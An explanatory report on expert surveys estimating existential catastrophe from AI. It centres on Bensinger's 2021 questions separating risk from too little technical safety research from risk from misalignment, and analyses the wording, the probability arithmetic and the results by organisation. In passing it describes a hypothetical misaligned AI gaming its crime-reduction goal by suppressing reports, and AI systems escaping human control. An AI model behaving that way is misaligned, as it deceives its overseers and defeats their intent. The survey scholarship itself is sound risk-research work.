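# Survey questions on AI catastrophe caused by too little technical safety research

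## Why surveys ask about causes of AI catastrophe separately

Surveys of AI risk ask researchers for the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster from which humanity would never recover. They go back at least to 2008, when people at a conference on global catastrophic risks estimated the chance that "superintelligent AI" would drive humanity extinct by 2100. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put similar questions to about 550 people between 2012 and 2014, and in 2016 the research group AI Impacts began an ongoing series of surveys of machine-learning authors. Most such surveys ask for one figure for one terrible outcome. A few ask how much of the danger comes from a particular cause, especially too little technical research on how to make AI systems safe.

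Surveys ask about specific causes because an overall probability of AI catastrophe is a poor guide to preventing one. Two people may both say 20%, one because they fear a war that AI makes worse and the other because they fear AI systems that escape human control. They would spend prevention money on quite different things.

### The terms

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been. The definition follows Bostrom, and its second half widens it a good deal. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow would count, even if everyone lived. "Drastic" is a matter of proportion. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organiser of a 2021 survey explained that losing one galaxy would not qualify, because one galaxy is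 a tiny share of what humanity might eventually reach, whereas losing a tenth of all reachable galaxies clearly would. (People in this field often count the very distant future, space settlement included.)

Respondents do not always follow the definition. An organiser of a 2020 survey suspected, in the same thread, that some people had read "existential catastrophe" as plain extinction despite the clarifying notes. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026; "x-risk" is short for existential risk) used the phrase "permanent human disempowerment", and one participant did not count a future in which humanity deliberately hands over to a successor species that keeps many human values. So some of the spread in any set of answers comes from people estimating slightly different events.

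Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what the people deploying it intended. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a robot police officer that is ordered to reduce the crime rate and makes it as hard as possible for people to report crimes. The measured rate falls, but the streets are no safer. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) gave their respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's description of the problem: with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

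Many conceivable AI catastrophes involve no misalignment. The 2020 survey listed five scenarios, including a war between humans made worse by developments in AI and the deliberate misuse of AI. In both, the AI could do exactly what its operators intended. The survey's definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" included both, because it covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, even if AI was only a necessary contributing factor.

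Technical safety research is research on how to make highly capable AI systems reliably produce good long-term outcomes. Two of its larger branches are interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a system, and evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it behaves. Governance work deals with laws, institutions, company policies and agreements between states. The 2026 survey lists advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States separately from technical safety research. Technical and governance work overlap, since a safety test can become a legal requirement, but they are distinct enough for most people to answer questions about just one of them.

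The AI Impacts surveys use a looser term. Grace and colleagues defined "AI safety research" as any AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. In 2023 half the respondents saw an added example about bias in AI systems, which is far from preventing extinction. The difference matters when comparing their answers with those of people who were thinking only about highly capable systems and the long run.

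### What a single probability already assumes

A total risk estimate is one probability covering every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. To give one, a person has to picture the coming decades, including how many people will work on safety research, whether they will have time to finish, and whether developers will use what they find. A respondent's expected research path is the amount and success of safety research they assume. Respondents rarely write theirs down, and most surveys do not ask for it.

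Two people can give the same total risk estimate for different reasons. For example, two hypothetical respondents, Anna and Ben, both put the total risk of catastrophe at 20%. Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that safety research falls short, with a 36% risk of catastrophe if it does and a 4% risk if it doesn't. Ben thinks there is only a 10% chance that it falls short, but he puts the risk at 92% if it does and 12% if it doesn't.

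| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that research falls short | 50% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe where it falls short | 36% | 92% |
| Risk of catastrophe elsewhere | 4% | 12% |
| Total risk estimate | 20% | 20% |
| Risk that too little research accounts for | 16 points | 8 points |

Each person's total risk is the average of the risks in the two kinds of future, weighted by how likely each kind is. Anna's total is half of 36% plus half of 4%, or 18 + 2 = 20%. Ben's is a tenth of 92% plus nine tenths of 12%, or 9.2 + 10.8 = 20%. If enough research lowered the risk in the bad futures to the level of the others, Anna's total would fall to 4% and Ben's to 12%. On that assumption, too little research accounts for 16 of Anna's 20 percentage points and 8 of Ben's.

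If *s* is the chance that research falls short, *h* the risk where it does and *l* the risk where it does not, the total risk is *sh* + (1 − *s*)*l*, and the part due to too little research is *s*(*h* − *l*). Subtracting *l*, which is easy to forget, leaves out catastrophes that would have happened even with enough research. Futures where research falls short contribute 18 percentage points to Anna's total, but 2 of those points would remain if research were adequate, because she expects some risk even then.

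Ben's figure is only 8 points because he expects enough safety research to be done, not because he thinks it unimportant. If safety research stopped tomorrow, so that it fell short in every possible future, his estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise from 20% to 92%, while Anna's would rise only to 36%.

The totals can also change when nothing about AI itself has changed. If governments announced a large programme of safety research and both respondents halved their estimates of the chance that research falls short, Anna's total would drop from 20% to 12%, but Ben's only from 20% to 16%. Neither would have changed their view of how dangerous a badly understood AI system would be, but someone comparing totals from before and after the announcement could easily mistake the drop for growing confidence in the technology.

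The arithmetic depends on the generous assumption that enough research would lower the risk in the bad futures to the level in the good ones. It may not, because futures with too little research are probably also futures in which companies are racing each other and governments are paying little attention, and research alone would not fix those problems. If it closed only half the gap in Anna's case, cutting the risk in her bad futures from 36% to 20%, it would lower her overall risk by 8 points instead of 16, and she would give the same answer as Ben for different reasons. Respondents also need a standard for "enough" research, and the 2021 survey gave them one by asking them to compare our future with that of an imagined world, otherwise like ours, that puts a huge effort into technical safety research.

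Two estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, both reported in September 2026, were not broken down by cause. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Later that month, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more.

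Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that it dwelt on human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. That seems a fair defence of asking for a total risk estimate, though it does not make the total more useful for deciding what to do. Splitting the risk by cause addresses van Erven's objection about mechanism, but not his complaints that the scenarios were vague about what the AI could do and when, and that they drew attention away from harms already happening.

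AI Impacts partly specified a cause in one of its survey questions. Some respondents estimated the chance of "future AI advances" causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Others estimated the chance of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" doing so. The second wording excludes catastrophes in which people keep full control of their systems and misuse them. It doesn't specify why control would fail. Researchers might not have found a method that works, or a developer might have skipped one that did. Additional research would help far more in the first case.

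Another approach is to study the beliefs behind experts' total risk estimates, informally called "P(doom)". Field (2025) surveyed AI experts about these beliefs in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, arguing that earlier surveys had left them unexamined. This can explain why one expert says 1% and another 50%, but it does not by itself show how much of either estimate more safety research would remove.

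### The surveys and what their questions isolate

The 2021 survey comes closest to asking for the last row of Anna and Ben's table. Its organiser sent two questions to people working on long-term AI risk. Question 1 asks for the chance that the future is drastically worse because of too little technical safety research, and Question 2 asks for the chance that it is drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers wanted. The two overlap heavily, but someone could answer them differently if, for instance, they expect developers to ignore a solution that researchers have already found.

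The 2020 survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked for a total risk estimate, and also for the risk if one community stopped all further work on AI safety and governance while everything else stayed the same. That community was people aligned with longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously), effective altruism (a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources) or rationality (a loosely organised community interested in better reasoning). Respondents can answer this question separately and give a higher number, which is good evidence that the ordinary total already takes the community's future work into account. The question is less precise than Question 1 because it removes governance work along with technical research, and because everyone outside the community keeps working.

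Respondents to the AI Impacts items don't give a probability. One item is about how valuable it is to work on Russell's problem today compared with other problems in AI. Another is about how much society should prioritise AI safety research relative to how much it does now. These items concern marginal value, meaning how much good a little more research would do, rather than how much risk a huge increase would remove. Anna and Ben might both answer "more", so their answers would not distinguish them. Each participant saw only part of the questionnaire, so far fewer people answered the priority question than the 738 who took part in 2022 and the 2,778 in 2023.

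Two later surveys focus less on the probability of catastrophe and more on the expected path of research. The technology company AE Studio asked alignment researchers how far they agreed that current research is on track to solve alignment before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The results are reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The other survey, from 2026, went to people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. It asked about total risk without separating causes, and separately asked where the community should direct more or fewer resources.

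| Year | People surveyed | Answers | What the question isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2022, 2023 | Authors at leading machine-learning venues | 167, 263 and 1,329 (priority question) | Value and priority of safety research |
| 2020 | Researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and some independents | 75 | Risk if one community's safety and governance work stops |
| 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 | Risk from too little technical research (Question 1); risk from misalignment (Question 2) |
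| 2024 | Alignment researchers who responded to posts on two online forums | About 125 | Whether current research is on track |
| 2026 | Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | 59 who agreed to publication | Where more or fewer resources should go |

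## What "as a result of not doing enough research" means

In Question 1 of his 2021 survey, Rob Bensinger asked how likely it was that "the overall value of the future" would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The wording leaves open what the research should have been enough for, and which other future to compare ours with.

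Bensinger clarified most of this in notes beneath the questions, and reading the notes can change an answer. One forum commenter, forecasting the results before Bensinger published them, at first took Question 1 to mean that a lack of the right research would be the key reason for the loss. The commenter's own answer was 2.5% under that interpretation and 4% after reading the notes.

### The notes

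Bensinger's note on technical safety research specifies "good-quality" work, so a lot of weak work would not be enough. It defines the research by its aim rather than its methods, which leaves some doubt about what counts. One respondent wondered whether "technical" could include philosophy and social science, and thought a broader reading might raise the answer, presumably because a broader effort would reduce the risk more.

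Bensinger measured "enough" against a large-effort world, one "otherwise maximally similar" to ours in which humanity puts a "huge civilizational effort" into technical safety research. As an example, he suggested a world with whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that copies a human mind into software. In that world, ten thousand top researchers, well managed and coordinated, work on safety for 200 subjective years, well before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and the technology somehow changes nothing else. The years are subjective because an emulated mind could think faster than a brain, so two centuries of work might fit into much less calendar time.

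That comes to two million researcher-years. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost $200 billion. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives roughly the same figure for the Apollo programme in current money. Top researchers cost much more than $100,000 a year, but a few rich countries could still pay the total. The time and coordination would be harder to secure.

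Bensinger also ruled out comparing the future with a world in which God suddenly hands humanity the "Optimal, Inhumanly Perfect Program". Almost any future would look poor by that comparison, however much research people had done, so the answers would mostly measure how far the world falls short of perfection. The gift would also solve the research problem even if people couldn't, whereas researchers in the large-effort world can find only what people are able to find. Bensinger didn't mind if some respondents thought the two comparisons had the same practical implications, for example because they expected two million researcher-years to produce the program.

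He originally planned to ask only Question 1, but added Question 2 at Carl Shulman's suggestion. Question 2 asks about the same drastic loss, but caused by AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". He explained in a note that someone might give a lower answer to Question 1 if they expected misalignment to remain a serious risk even after a huge research effort.

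Question 2 doesn't specify which future to use as a comparison. One respondent imagined a world in which AI systems somehow do what their deployers want, and asked whether to compare it with the default future or with a world in which humanity makes a serious effort to solve the problem. They chose the default future. Another answered 50% because the question seemed to include futures where humanity never builds advanced AI and so never gets its benefits, but would have said about 15% on a narrower reading. These comments support the advice in Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, an issue of a newsletter on AI alignment, to read the exact questions because the results could be quite sensitive to their wording.

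### The probability in Question 1

Given the notes, the answer to Question 1 is the probability that our future will be drastically worse than the future of the large-effort world. If each world either suffers a drastic loss or does not, there are four possible pairs of outcomes.

Let *b* be the chance that both worlds suffer the loss, *q* the chance that only ours does, and *r* the chance that only the large-effort world does. The total risk estimate is *b* + *q*, and the risk in the large-effort world is *b* + *r*. The difference is *q* − *r*, the chance that the effort prevents a loss minus the chance that it causes one, whereas Question 1 is about *q* alone.

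Anna, the imaginary respondent who put the total risk at 20%, thought enough research would reduce it to 4%. Those two figures don't determine her answer to Question 1, as two versions of her beliefs show.

| | The effort never causes a loss | The effort causes a loss in 3% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in both worlds (*b*) | 4% | 1% |
| Loss only in our world (*q*, Question 1) | 16% | 19% |
| Loss only in the large-effort world (*r*) | 0% | 3% |
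| Loss in neither | 80% | 77% |
| Total risk estimate (*b* + *q*) | 20% | 20% |
| Risk in the large-effort world (*b* + *r*) | 4% | 4% |
| Difference between the two risks (*q* − *r*) | 16% | 16% |

Statisticians have met the same problem in medicine and law. In *Probabilities of causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) studied the chance that an effect would occur with a given cause and would not occur without it. They showed that the risk with the cause minus the risk without it is a lower limit on this chance. This difference equals the chance under a condition they call monotonicity, or "no prevention", which here means that having less research never prevents a loss. The upper limit is the smaller of the risk with the cause and the chance of escaping harm without it. For Anna those are 20% and 96%, so her answer to Question 1 could be anywhere from 16% to 20%.

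The effort could plausibly cause harm. One respondent pointed out that the people deploying AI may want things that are bad for the future, in which case the world might be better off if their systems failed to obey. Research that made AI obedient would remove that protection. A would-be dictator could be worse with a reliable AI than with an unreliable one, and politics in the large-effort world would be no better than in ours. No one knows how often this would happen, but people who worry about misuse shouldn't set *r* to zero without considering it.

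The two worlds can also differ by luck. Someone might believe that technical research makes no difference, and that each world has a 4% chance of a loss that depends on accidents. If the accidents happen independently in the two worlds, only ours suffers the loss in 0.04 × 0.96, or about 3.8%, of pairs, and only the large-effort world does in another 3.8%. The difference between the risks is correctly zero, but *q* is nearly 4%, even though on this view none of it is due to a shortage of research.

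Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses a similar oddity. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to a worldwide dictatorship a century later, through a long chain of accidents that affect who is born. It seems strange to call the help a catastrophe, and one remedy she considers is to judge events by expected value, the probability-weighted average of their possible outcomes. Tian and Pearl compare the outcomes with and without the cause under the same background conditions, so a coin that lands heads in one world lands heads in the other. Bensinger's phrase "otherwise maximally similar" seems to call for the same comparison, in which case the person who thinks research is useless should answer zero.

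An estimate of total risk is the wrong answer to Question 1 because it includes losses that would happen with or without enough safety research. People can easily lose this distinction when they quote survey figures, and Shah asked his readers not to link to the results with the words "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI".

A subtler mistake is to give the probability of catastrophe *if* humanity does too little research. This figure assumes the failure, whereas the answer to Question 1 also depends on how likely that failure is. Ben, the other imaginary respondent, expected research to fall short only 10% of the time but thought the consequences would then be terrible. He would answer 92% on the mistaken reading and 8% on the correct one. The mistaken figure also depends on what "too little" means. If it means anything short of ten thousand researchers for 200 years, humanity is almost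 certain to do too little, and the figure is roughly Ben's total risk estimate of 20%.

One reader of the results suspected that the respondents with the highest answers had made this mistake despite the notes. Another commenter replied that at least one person in the field really does hold such a view, and expected that the respondents had meant what they wrote. A comment from a respondent who answered above 95% to both questions gives this reply some support. That respondent would have lowered their answer to Question 2 to about 85% if catastrophes caused by developers who didn't care what happened were not counted as unintended. Someone who had already assumed misalignment would have had little reason to make that adjustment.

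The answer to Question 1 doesn't determine the marginal value of research, meaning the good that a little more would do. A respondent who thinks that nothing short of the full two million researcher-years would help could answer 80% and still regard another hundred researchers as nearly worthless. Another might think the full effort would remove only two percentage points of risk, but that the next thousand researchers would achieve most of that reduction. If additional research never does harm, the answer to Question 1 is an upper limit on the risk that any smaller increase could prevent.

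The risk counted in answers to Question 1 can also be counted under other causes. Suppose a catastrophe happens because researchers had no safe method and governments let companies race ahead without one, and fixing either problem would have prevented it. The catastrophe then results from too little technical research and equally from too little governance. If a survey asked about both causes in the same form, the two answers could add up to more than the total risk.

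### Cases that test the definition

Suppose that no method can make highly capable AI reliably safe. Then ten thousand researchers won't find one in 200 years, the large-effort world builds dangerous AI just as ours does, and the loss adds to the answer to Question 2 but not to Question 1. But the researchers might discover that the problem has no solution, and *How hard a problem is alignment?* argues that clear evidence of this would make an enforced pause before AGI the only rational course. If the large-effort world found such evidence and stopped while ours continued, our loss would be the result of too little research. So a respondent who is certain that the problem is insoluble should still allow for the chance that two centuries of work would prove it and that governments would listen.

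Bensinger had earlier used a different wording in a 2017 prediction about what safety researchers believed. He described a drastic loss because the research community "will fail to solve one or more technical AI safety problems". He later called this reasonably close to Question 1, and for most purposes it is. But if a problem is insoluble, the community will fail to solve it however hard it tries, so the prediction would count losses that Question 1 leaves out.

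Researchers might find a method that the company building AGI then ignores. One respondent found Question 1 ambiguous about such failures and decided to include them. Under the definition, the loss counts if two million researcher-years would have changed what the company did. For example, a company might ignore a method because it makes the product slower or more expensive, and more research might have produced a cheaper one that the company would have used. If the company would have ignored any method, the loss doesn't count.

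The timing is harder to interpret. Bensinger placed the effort well before AGI, which one respondent thought could describe two very different worlds. In one, the ten thousand researchers build the first AGI themselves, slowly and with safety in mind. In the other, they give a blueprint to whoever is building it, who may or may not follow it. The respondent assumed the second but was much more hopeful about the first. The blueprint reading fits the note better, since in a world otherwise like ours the same companies would be building the systems.

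That reading is awkward because some safety research may be impossible until there are very capable systems to run experiments on. A respondent who believes this could think that research in the last few years before AGI matters enormously and still give a low answer to Question 1, because the huge effort comes too early to do that research.

Technical research might also help with problems unrelated to misalignment. One respondent gave a higher answer to Question 1 than to Question 2 because a truly massive effort could "fix coordination failures", meaning failures of people or states to cooperate when cooperation would benefit them all. The respondent's examples included nuclear war and climate change, but they admitted to having no real idea what probability to attach to this. If better AI tools would have averted a nuclear war, Question 1 covers the war, so long as the research that produced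 the tools fits Bensinger's description. An answer to Question 1 could then exceed a total risk estimate that covers only catastrophes caused by AI, because the war need not involve AI.

A civilisation willing to keep ten thousand of its best researchers on safety for two centuries is probably a careful one, and would probably regulate its AI companies better too. A couple of respondents noticed this. One inferred from the emulation story that the civilisation must be willing to sacrifice a good deal of competitiveness, and that this willingness would remove most of the risk.

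Philosophers call this kind of reasoning backtracking, because it goes from a supposed event back to whatever must have led to it. Greaves illustrates the problem with a secretly permanent dictatorship. If the public discovered that nobody could overthrow it, the regime probably would be permanent, but the discovery wouldn't have made it so. To learn what the discovery would cause, one keeps the rest of history as it was and adds only the discovery. Tian and Pearl define a counterfactual by the same rule, as an outside intervention that makes one condition true with the least possible change to everything else.

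The emulation story seems designed to rule out better governance as the reason for the research effort, since it gives the researchers an origin unrelated to good politics. Better governance that would explain the effort therefore doesn't belong in the comparison, but better governance that follows from the findings does, for example if researchers demonstrate a danger and governments act on it. If Anna pictured a better-governed world with a risk of 1% instead of 4%, and no harm from the effort, her answer would rise from 16% to 19%, and three points of it would have nothing to do with research.

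The commenter who moved from 2.5% to 4% doubted that anyone could limit the comparison to technical research. The commenter thought ten thousand able people would notice fairly early that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical, and would drift into moral philosophy, political science and governance. If told to stick to technical safety, they would do the other work anyway and make it look technical. This prediction seems right for clever people with 200 years to work, so a respondent has to decide how closely the imaginary researchers would follow the instruction.

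### How much worse is "drastically" worse

Bensinger left the size of the loss vague, and a commenter on the results asked whether "drastically less" was relative or absolute. A future 99.9% as good as it could have been is excellent in relative terms, but if that future is nearly boundless, the missing thousandth is still an enormous absolute loss. Bensinger had meant a large relative change, which was why he wrote "overall" and borrowed some of Nick Bostrom's language. As he understood it, every day of delay in settling space loses hundreds of thousands of stars, so almost anything people do today could count as a catastrophe on the absolute reading.

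He added that none of the respondents had expressed this confusion, though one came close, calling the phrase "confusing" because it could describe either a wonderful future that might have been drastically better or the destruction of the world. That respondent gave an answer somewhere in between.

The commenter then asked how large a loss had to be. Some longtermists might regard 90% of the possible value as basically a victory, and some respondents might have taken "drastically" to mean a loss of 30% or 50%. Bensinger still counted a loss of a tenth, as in his example of the galaxies, but thought losing 0.1% would be very bad without quite being existential. The commenter found little in Bostrom's writing to settle the question. Bostrom had argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. At that rate,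 a century's delay loses about one ten-millionth of the future's value. A loss that small is presumably not a catastrophe, but the threshold could still be far below 10%.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), set a much higher threshold. He left it vague on purpose, but required that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recommends defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, and puts smaller lasting losses in a separate category. Losing 40% of the future's value would not be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

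Bensinger found that odd, because he had wanted to distinguish a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss far more often than a 90% loss from a 40% loss. But when he checked Bostrom's later work, he found "flawed realization", a type of existential catastrophe in which humanity achieves only a small fraction of what it could have, and concluded that Bostrom's view was closer to Ord's than to his own. He still thought his own definition was more useful and a more natural reading of "drastically". He also thought it might be for the best that he hadn't put it in the survey, since respondents' views were probably closer to Ord's.

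Greaves accepts that "large" is vague, because the concept itself is vague in the same way, and she would allow either 90% or 50% as the fraction that counts as large. To make such percentages meaningful, she measures the value of humanity's future as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A 40% loss is then 40% of that amount, and there is no need to decide where zero lies on a universal scale of value.

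Whether the threshold affects an answer depends on how bad a failure the respondent expects. Bensinger had left the threshold vague partly because many AI catastrophes would be so extreme that the exact line wouldn't matter, and someone who expects failure to destroy 98% or more of the future's value will give the same figure at any of the proposed thresholds. But another respondent might see a 15% chance of that and a further 25% chance that, because of too little research, the future turns out about a third less valuable than in the large-effort world. This person should answer 40% under Bensinger's threshold and 15% under Ord's.

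Bensinger agreed that he would probably put a number in the question if he ran the survey again. Another commenter suggested asking for the probability of losing at least 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% of the future's value, though probably not all five at once, because one answer could influence the next.

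## The 2021 survey of AI risk researchers and its results

Bensinger ran his survey to test a prediction he had made in September 2017, after private conversations with several AI safety researchers. He had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to Question 1, that the future would lose much of its value because of unsolved technical safety problems. The organisations were the companies OpenAI and DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit with a reputation for pessimism about AI, where Bensinger worked.

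The prediction came up again in April 2021. Carlsmith (2021), in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned AI systems that seek power at about 5%. Bensinger replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that being 95% sure of avoiding such a disaster was "an awful lot of confidence". He also complained that effective altruists habitually gave low figures for AI risk in public, partly for fear of sounding alarmist. One of his examples was the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 had put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10%. If his prediction was right, four in five specialists were above the top of that range, and readers of the summary would never have known. (The comparison was a little loose, since his own claim had no time limit.)

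The same day, Rohin Shah offered to bet against the prediction, and thought it had probably been false in 2017 too. Carlsmith wrote that it didn't fit what he had heard from specialists outside MIRI, and that he would like to see more public data. Bensinger and Shah continued the discussion by email, and the survey went out on 3 May.

### Who received it

Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He asked a representative at each of OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy to pass the survey to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work. He had meant to ask only technical safety researchers at the five organisations in his prediction, but Shah persuaded him to add Open Philanthropy and people who work on strategy and forecasting.

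About 117 people received the survey and 44 answered by 26 May, a response rate of roughly 38%. The number of recipients is approximate because CHAI's representative gave a number from memory, and FHI's representative erred on the side of including people, five to eight of whom might not have belonged. At OpenAI, the link went into a Slack channel of 85 people with a request that only those who fitted the description reply, and someone there guessed how many people fitted it.

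Respondents could tick one box if they had done a lot of technical safety research and another if they had done a lot of governance or strategy work. They could also name their employer. Of the 27 who did, none named DeepMind. Bensinger could see respondents' names, but he removed them and shuffled the order of the answers before publishing the spreadsheet.

### The answers

For Question 1, the mean answer was about 30% and the median was 20%. For Question 2, the mean was about 40% and the median was 30%. Answers to both questions ranged from about 2% to 98%. These averages exclude one respondent, who gave ranges (10–50% and 10–90%) instead of single figures. Bensinger published the data with little analysis. The further breakdowns in this section are this report's own calculations from his spreadsheet.

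| Answer | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 6 | 4 |
| 10–19% | 14 | 10 |
| 20–30% | 11 | 8 |
| 31–47% | 0 | 3 |
| 48–60% | 5 | 7 |
| Over 60% | 7 | 11 |

The mean answer to Question 1 was about 30%, but only one person gave that answer, and no one chose a figure between 30% and 48%. The 31 people at or below 30% averaged 14%, and the 12 people above the gap averaged 71%. The mean combines a large group that sees a serious but fairly small risk with a smaller group that thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. The median is a better summary, but it doesn't reflect the second group at all.

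Of the 43 respondents who gave single figures, 29 gave a higher answer to Question 2, 9 gave the same answer to both, and 5 gave a higher answer to Question 1. Most of the gaps were small. The median respondent's answer to Question 1 was about 83% of their answer to Question 2, as it was for the two people who each answered 25% to Question 1 and 30% to Question 2. Dividing the survey's median for Question 1 by its median for Question 2 gives 67%, which makes the gap look larger than it was for most respondents.

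The means differ by ten percentage points largely because of a few respondents. Five people account for half of the total difference, including one who answered 20% to Question 1 and 90% to Question 2. So a typical respondent gave answers consistent with the view that a lack of technical research lay behind most of the misalignment risk. A minority of 12 people, whose answers to Question 1 were at most half their answers to Question 2, thought that much of the risk would remain even with a huge research effort.

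### Differences between groups

| Group | Answers | Question 1: mean | Question 1: median | Question 2: mean | Question 2: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 43 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Technical research only | 26 | 34% | 22.5% | 42% | 35% |
| Strategy or governance only | 10 | 19% | 12% | 32% | 16.5% |
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 10% | 27% | 15% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 12.5% | 21% | 26% |
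| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 17.5% | 35% | 42.5% |
| CHAI | 2 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| No employer named | 16 | 33% | 20% | 45% | 35% |

The technical researchers appear more worried than the strategy researchers, partly because of the respondents from MIRI. Four of the five ticked only the technical box, and none ticked only the strategy box. Without those four, the technical researchers' means for Questions 1 and 2 fall to 28% and 36%, compared with 19% and 32% for the strategy researchers. The strategy group is also so small that one respondent, who answered 80% and 95%, raises its mean for Question 1 from 12% to 19%.

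The difference between MIRI and everyone else is much harder to explain away. Bensinger later reported in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a post inviting forecasts before the results came out, that people who named another employer averaged about 19% on Question 1, against 70% for MIRI. One of the five MIRI respondents answered 26%, however. CHAI's row is the average of two people's answers, 10% and 68%, so it can't be used to characterize CHAI.

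### How the predictions did

Bensinger tested his 2017 prediction on the 19 respondents who named one of his five organisations and had ticked at least one of the research boxes. Eleven of them, or 58%, gave more than 10% to Question 1. Among the 15 who had done technical research it was 10, or 67%. He called this "a far cry" from 80%, and thought that views had probably shifted since 2017 but that his original claim now looked doubtful too. If 80% of the field really had been above 10%, a random 19 would include 11 or fewer only about one time in forty. (These 19 weren't random, of course.)

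Bensinger's prediction failed more narrowly than the percentages suggest. Five of the eight people who didn't meet it had answered exactly 10%. If he had predicted "at least 10%", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have met it. People tend to round when they give probabilities like these, and ten of the 43 respondents answered exactly 10% to Question 1, so the outcome of a prediction with a 10% threshold depended on which way they rounded.

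The wording of the 2017 claim also mattered, because it covered insoluble problems. Question 2 covers them too, and 15 of the 19 (79%) gave it more than 10%. Since Question 2 also counts cases where developers ignore a solution, the right figure for the 2017 claim is probably between 58% and 79%.

The assumption behind Bensinger's prediction did turn out to be badly wrong. He had expected much of the field to give probabilities well above 10%, not clustered just over it. Of the 14 people in his test who didn't work at MIRI, only two gave more than 25% to Question 1.

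Forum readers mostly underestimated the answers, though most of those who made forecasts knew the field fairly well. Six people forecast the median answer to Question 1, and five of them guessed too low. Sam Clarke, who had helped run the 2020 survey, predicted a median of 5% for both questions. Another forecaster expected respondents from MIRI to average 40% on Question 1 and everyone else 7%, and both guesses were less than 60% of the actual figures.

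### Objections to the figures

People who fear AI more may have been more likely to answer the survey, and Bensinger gave this as a reason for caution when he published the results. He found that people who received the survey late were no less likely to respond, but this doesn't show whether optimists ignored it. He also noticed that respondents who gave high probabilities wrote more substantive comments. If pessimists are keener to explain themselves, they may also be keener to respond.

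Nonresponse could have a large effect on the mean. If the 73 people who didn't answer would have averaged 10% on Question 1, the mean across all recipients would be about 17%, not 30%. No evidence supports the 10% figure, but the data don't rule it out.

Another kind of selection happens before any survey, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take a job making it safe. Carlsmith gave this as one reason not to treat safety researchers like the climate scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the same forum discussion, Max Daniel pointed out that it isn't obvious which way to correct for this. If everyone's estimate is a noisy guess at the truth, the people who guessed high will have joined the field, and the true figure is lower than their estimates. But some people may be better at noticing warning signs, in which case the estimates of those who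 joined early would be more reliable, and the survey results fit this explanation equally well.

Ryan Carey, commenting after the results, thought that the low public estimates were also biased. He contrasted a camp at about 3%, which included Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours, with safety researchers at about 30%. He argued that people protect their reputations by giving low figures, while safety researchers are a self-selected group with severe concerns. He seems partly right, but some of the difference comes from the questions, since Carlsmith's 5% covered only the period up to 2070 and Bensinger's questions had no end date. Concern for reputation also can't explain the whole gap, because earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower averages than this one too.

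Respondents also knew that Bensinger was running the survey. Two days before it went out, he had written in the forum argument that he expected catastrophe with more than 95% probability if the first AI systems able to match top scientists were as opaque as those of 2020. He acknowledged that respondents who had followed the argument might have anchored on his estimate or wanted to please him. They did not simply copy it, since 16 of the 43 gave 10% or less to Question 1, but a smaller shift, say from 10% to 15%, would not be detectable in these data.

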